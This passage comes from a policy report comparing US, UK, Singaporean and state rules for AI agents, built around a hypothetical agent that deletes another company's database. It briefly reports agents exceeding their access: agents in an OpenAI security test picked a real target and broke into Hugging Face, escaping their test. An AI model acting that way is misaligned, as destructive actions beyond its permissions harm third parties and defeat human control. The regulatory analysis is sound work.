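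California's privacy agency issued rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making technology for "significant decisions" have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. These decisions concern financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must notify people before using the technology, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology in their case.

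The agency narrowed these rules before adopting them in 2025. An earlier draft covered technology that was a key factor in a person's decision, but the final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

The two states can therefore treat the same agent differently. If an agent scores ten job applicants and a recruiter studies all ten files before choosing, Colorado's law probably applies because the scores influence the choice. California's rules do not apply if the recruiter understands the scores, has the authority to overrule them and considers other information. But if the recruiter reads only the three highest-scoring files, the agent has in effect rejected the other seven applicants, and California's rules probably cover those rejections.

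Neither law covers the timber supplier's agent, because deleting a database is not a decision about anyone's loan or job. Colorado's original law would not have covered it either, because it also defined high-risk systems by their role in consequential decisions and, unlike the EU's list, had no entry for critical infrastructure.

These laws can still help with some later consequences. Suppose the agent had changed income figures in the database instead of deleting them, and a bank had then refused somebody a loan based on its scoring tool. In Colorado, the applicant could correct the figure and ask for a person to reconsider, but that would repair only one decision. If the agent had changed 10,000 records, each applicant would have to discover the mistake separately. The database company would have no rights under the law.

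### Singapore: deploying an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (22 January 2026), an announcement by the ministry MDDI, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. It would therefore cover the timber supplier, even though the supplier's agent only manages orders.

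Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the framework's four parts as limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place and enabling end users to act responsibly.

To limit risks, an organisation should consider how sensitive the agent's data is, whether the agent can change systems or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It should then give the agent only the tools and access the task requires. The timber supplier could have followed this advice by giving its agent a command for cancelling single orders but none for deleting a database. The EU classifies agents mainly by their purpose, so this precaution would not change whether the agent is high-risk there.

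Human accountability starts with deciding who is responsible for what, both inside the organisation and in contracts with suppliers. The framework recommends that organisations require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and check that this approval works in practice. According to Computer Weekly, the framework addresses risks including automation bias and unauthorised actions.

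The technical controls include testing before deployment, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. Organisations should also tell users what an agent can do and train employees who work with one.

The framework explicitly covers errors that pass between agents. In one example, an agent invents an inventory figure and other agents then order too much or too little. The framework recommends testing agents together as well as separately, because testing a single agent would miss these errors. It also warns that agents can disrupt connected systems, for instance by deleting live code or sending an outside service too many requests. The second danger closely resembles what happened at RubyGems four months later.

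This advice is easiest to follow when one organisation controls all the agents. The timber supplier could test its agent with its own accounting agent, but hardly with every customer's purchasing agent. It could still restrict what its agent does when another company's agent sends a request, and that restriction would have prevented the deletion.

The framework's main weakness is that it is voluntary. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, but this accountability comes from other laws. A court might still use the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, so it could have some influence even over companies that ignore it.

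IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many organisations have adopted the framework or whether their agents cause fewer accidents.

A draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require consumers' agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before they can act on large online platforms (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The FTC would evaluate each agent within 180 days of its submission and could authorise independent bodies to certify agents. According to a one-page summary from Senator Warner's office, an agent with access to somebody's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which roughly means putting that person's interests first.

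The summary also mentions privacy and security risks to the services that agents access, so the bill aims to give third-party systems some protection. But the bill would not cover a timber company's agent that works with a small database company. Registration has the same problem as the EU's conformity assessment, because an agent may behave differently after the FTC has evaluated it.

### The UK: existing law and its regulators

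Four British regulators work together on digital matters through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which oversees data protection, and Ofcom, which regulates communications. On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on agents that act for consumers. It explains how existing law applies to these agents, what each regulator is already doing about them, and how the four will work together as more people use them.

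The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, states that a business is responsible for what an agent does "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers.

This comparison works better in consumer law than in negligence law, because consumer law places the duty directly on the business. If a shop's agent gives customers false information about refunds, the shop has misled them, and nobody has to decide whether the agent was careless.

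On 24 November Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. The CMA (2026) responded the same day that the usual consumer protection rules apply. Meta must give people clear information about the product, leave out nothing important, and offer fair terms. The regulator did not need a new law or a definition of an AI agent to take this position.

General law can also impose duties before anything goes wrong. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Some of these products may need the regulator's authorisation at launch. Others could come to need it as they change, so a company has to keep checking.

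British law would cover only parts of the deleted database case. Consumer law offers little to the database company, the online shop or the clinic, because all three are businesses. Data protection law helps, because accidentally destroying personal data counts as a data breach. The clinic would have to consider whether to report the loss of its patients' bookings to the ICO, and the database company would have to inform the clinic. These duties fall on the organisations that held the data, not on the timber supplier whose agent deleted it.

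One incident may also fall under several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service, which could involve all four regulators. In its analysis of an earlier paper by the regulators, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, Ashurst also raises the "many hands" problem, where errors cascade between agents and it becomes harder to tell which company is responsible. The CMA's principle that a business is responsible for its agent is of limited use in such cases until someone has identified the business.

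The regulators depend partly on companies telling them about new products in time. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what it expects from firms that launch personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's finding that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He thinks the government should also publish rules for agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, because mistakes there can have serious consequences and a consumer regulator will not make them its main concern.

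### The United States: existing law and new remarks on agents

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. A company that advertised an agent as unable to delete files would break this rule if the agent could delete them.

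The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was long reluctant to use these powers against AI companies. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against a case involving Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The agency set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after he became chair. A month later, the head of its consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its planned rules (Bloomberg Law, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026). In April 2026, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator for AI (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026).

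Ferguson sounded tougher after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing agents as independent actors. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes his argument that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson still opposed new laws for now, saying regulators should first find out whether consumer protection and product liability law are enough.

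*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Ferguson also said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems were following somebody's instructions. This is only partly true of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told its agents to find and exploit security flaws, but in a closed test, and by its account the agents chose the real target themselves. His legal conclusion does not depend on this point, because OpenAI also chose the task and built the test environment that failed to contain the agents.

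Companies can infer from the remarks what kind of evidence the FTC is likely to ask for. Zweifel-Keegan goes further and thinks the remarks create a de facto federal standard, under which companies need detailed logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That seems too strong. Hennis points out that the remarks were made at a conference and are not a rule, and a company that keeps poor logs has not broken the law for that reason alone.

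The FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives. The investigation could show whether Section 5 covers agents that escape from a test, which is also unclear under the AI Act.

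Section 5 might cover the deleted database, because a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, so the online shop could qualify. But the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the agency to obtain refunds for victims. The timber supplier might therefore only have to promise to control its agent better.

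The FTC also usually acts after the damage is done. Ferguson has said of this approach, "We see how things go and then we address problems as they arise" (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). This avoids burdening harmless agents but leaves the first victims without protection.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, fits agents badly because it covers only intentional access by a person. If nobody at a company wanted its agent to break into a server, a prosecutor may be unable to prove intent. Intent is harder to prove the more independently the agent chooses its target, so autonomy can reduce a company's responsibility under this law.

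California has barred a similar argument in civil cases. Since 1 January 2026, under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law would apply to the timber supplier if the deletion happened in California, even though the supplier's agent made no decision about a person. But the law only removes a defence. The database company would still have to show that the supplier owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and the supplier could still argue that somebody else caused the damage.

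### What US standards work has produced

General laws rarely tell a company which precautions to take, but technical standards could. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for teams of agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers in January 2026 how to secure agents, and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. A NIST concept paper from the same period discusses how agents could prove their identity and permissions to other systems.

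These first documents are questions and proposals, so companies have nothing to comply with yet. The work on identity could be the most useful for third-party systems. If the timber supplier's agent had been required to present a permission limited to the supplier's own orders, the database company's software could have refused the command to delete everyone else's. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies often include it in their contracts, which gives contractors a commercial reason to follow it.

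### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What triggers a duty | Does it cover the deleted database? | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Material influence on a consequential decision | No | State attorney general | Damage without a decision about a person |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Replacing a human in a significant decision | No | Privacy agency and attorney general | The same, plus decisions with real human involvement |
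| Singapore's framework | Deploying an agent | Yes | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Companies that choose not to follow it |
| UK consumer, data and financial law | Breach of a general duty, or doing regulated business | Partly, through data protection | The regulator for each field | Losses of businesses that are not consumers |
| US FTC Act | An unfair or deceptive practice | Possibly | FTC | Prevention, and money for victims |

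The two state laws are the most precise, because a bank, for example, can usually tell whether it is making a decision about a loan. Singapore's framework best fits the ways agents fail, but it is not binding. General law in Britain and the United States already applies to a wide range of companies, but its strength depends on the regulator's powers and priorities. The Rytr case shows how much those priorities can change without any change to the wording of the law.

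These approaches can also be combined. A regulator enforcing a general duty could treat Singapore's advice on permissions as an example of reasonable care, and a state could keep its rules on decisions about people alongside both. Companies that operate in several countries may find it simplest to restrict and log all their agents in the same way.

No outcome data yet show which approach works better. Colorado's law has not started to apply, many Californian businesses have until January to comply, Singapore's framework is less than a year old, and the FTC has not finished its investigation. Even a few years of incident figures could mislead, because careful companies are more likely to follow a voluntary framework, and fewer accidents among them would not prove that the framework had prevented any. A fairer test would compare similar companies before and after a rule became binding, but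 regulators would have to start collecting figures on agents and accidents beforehand.
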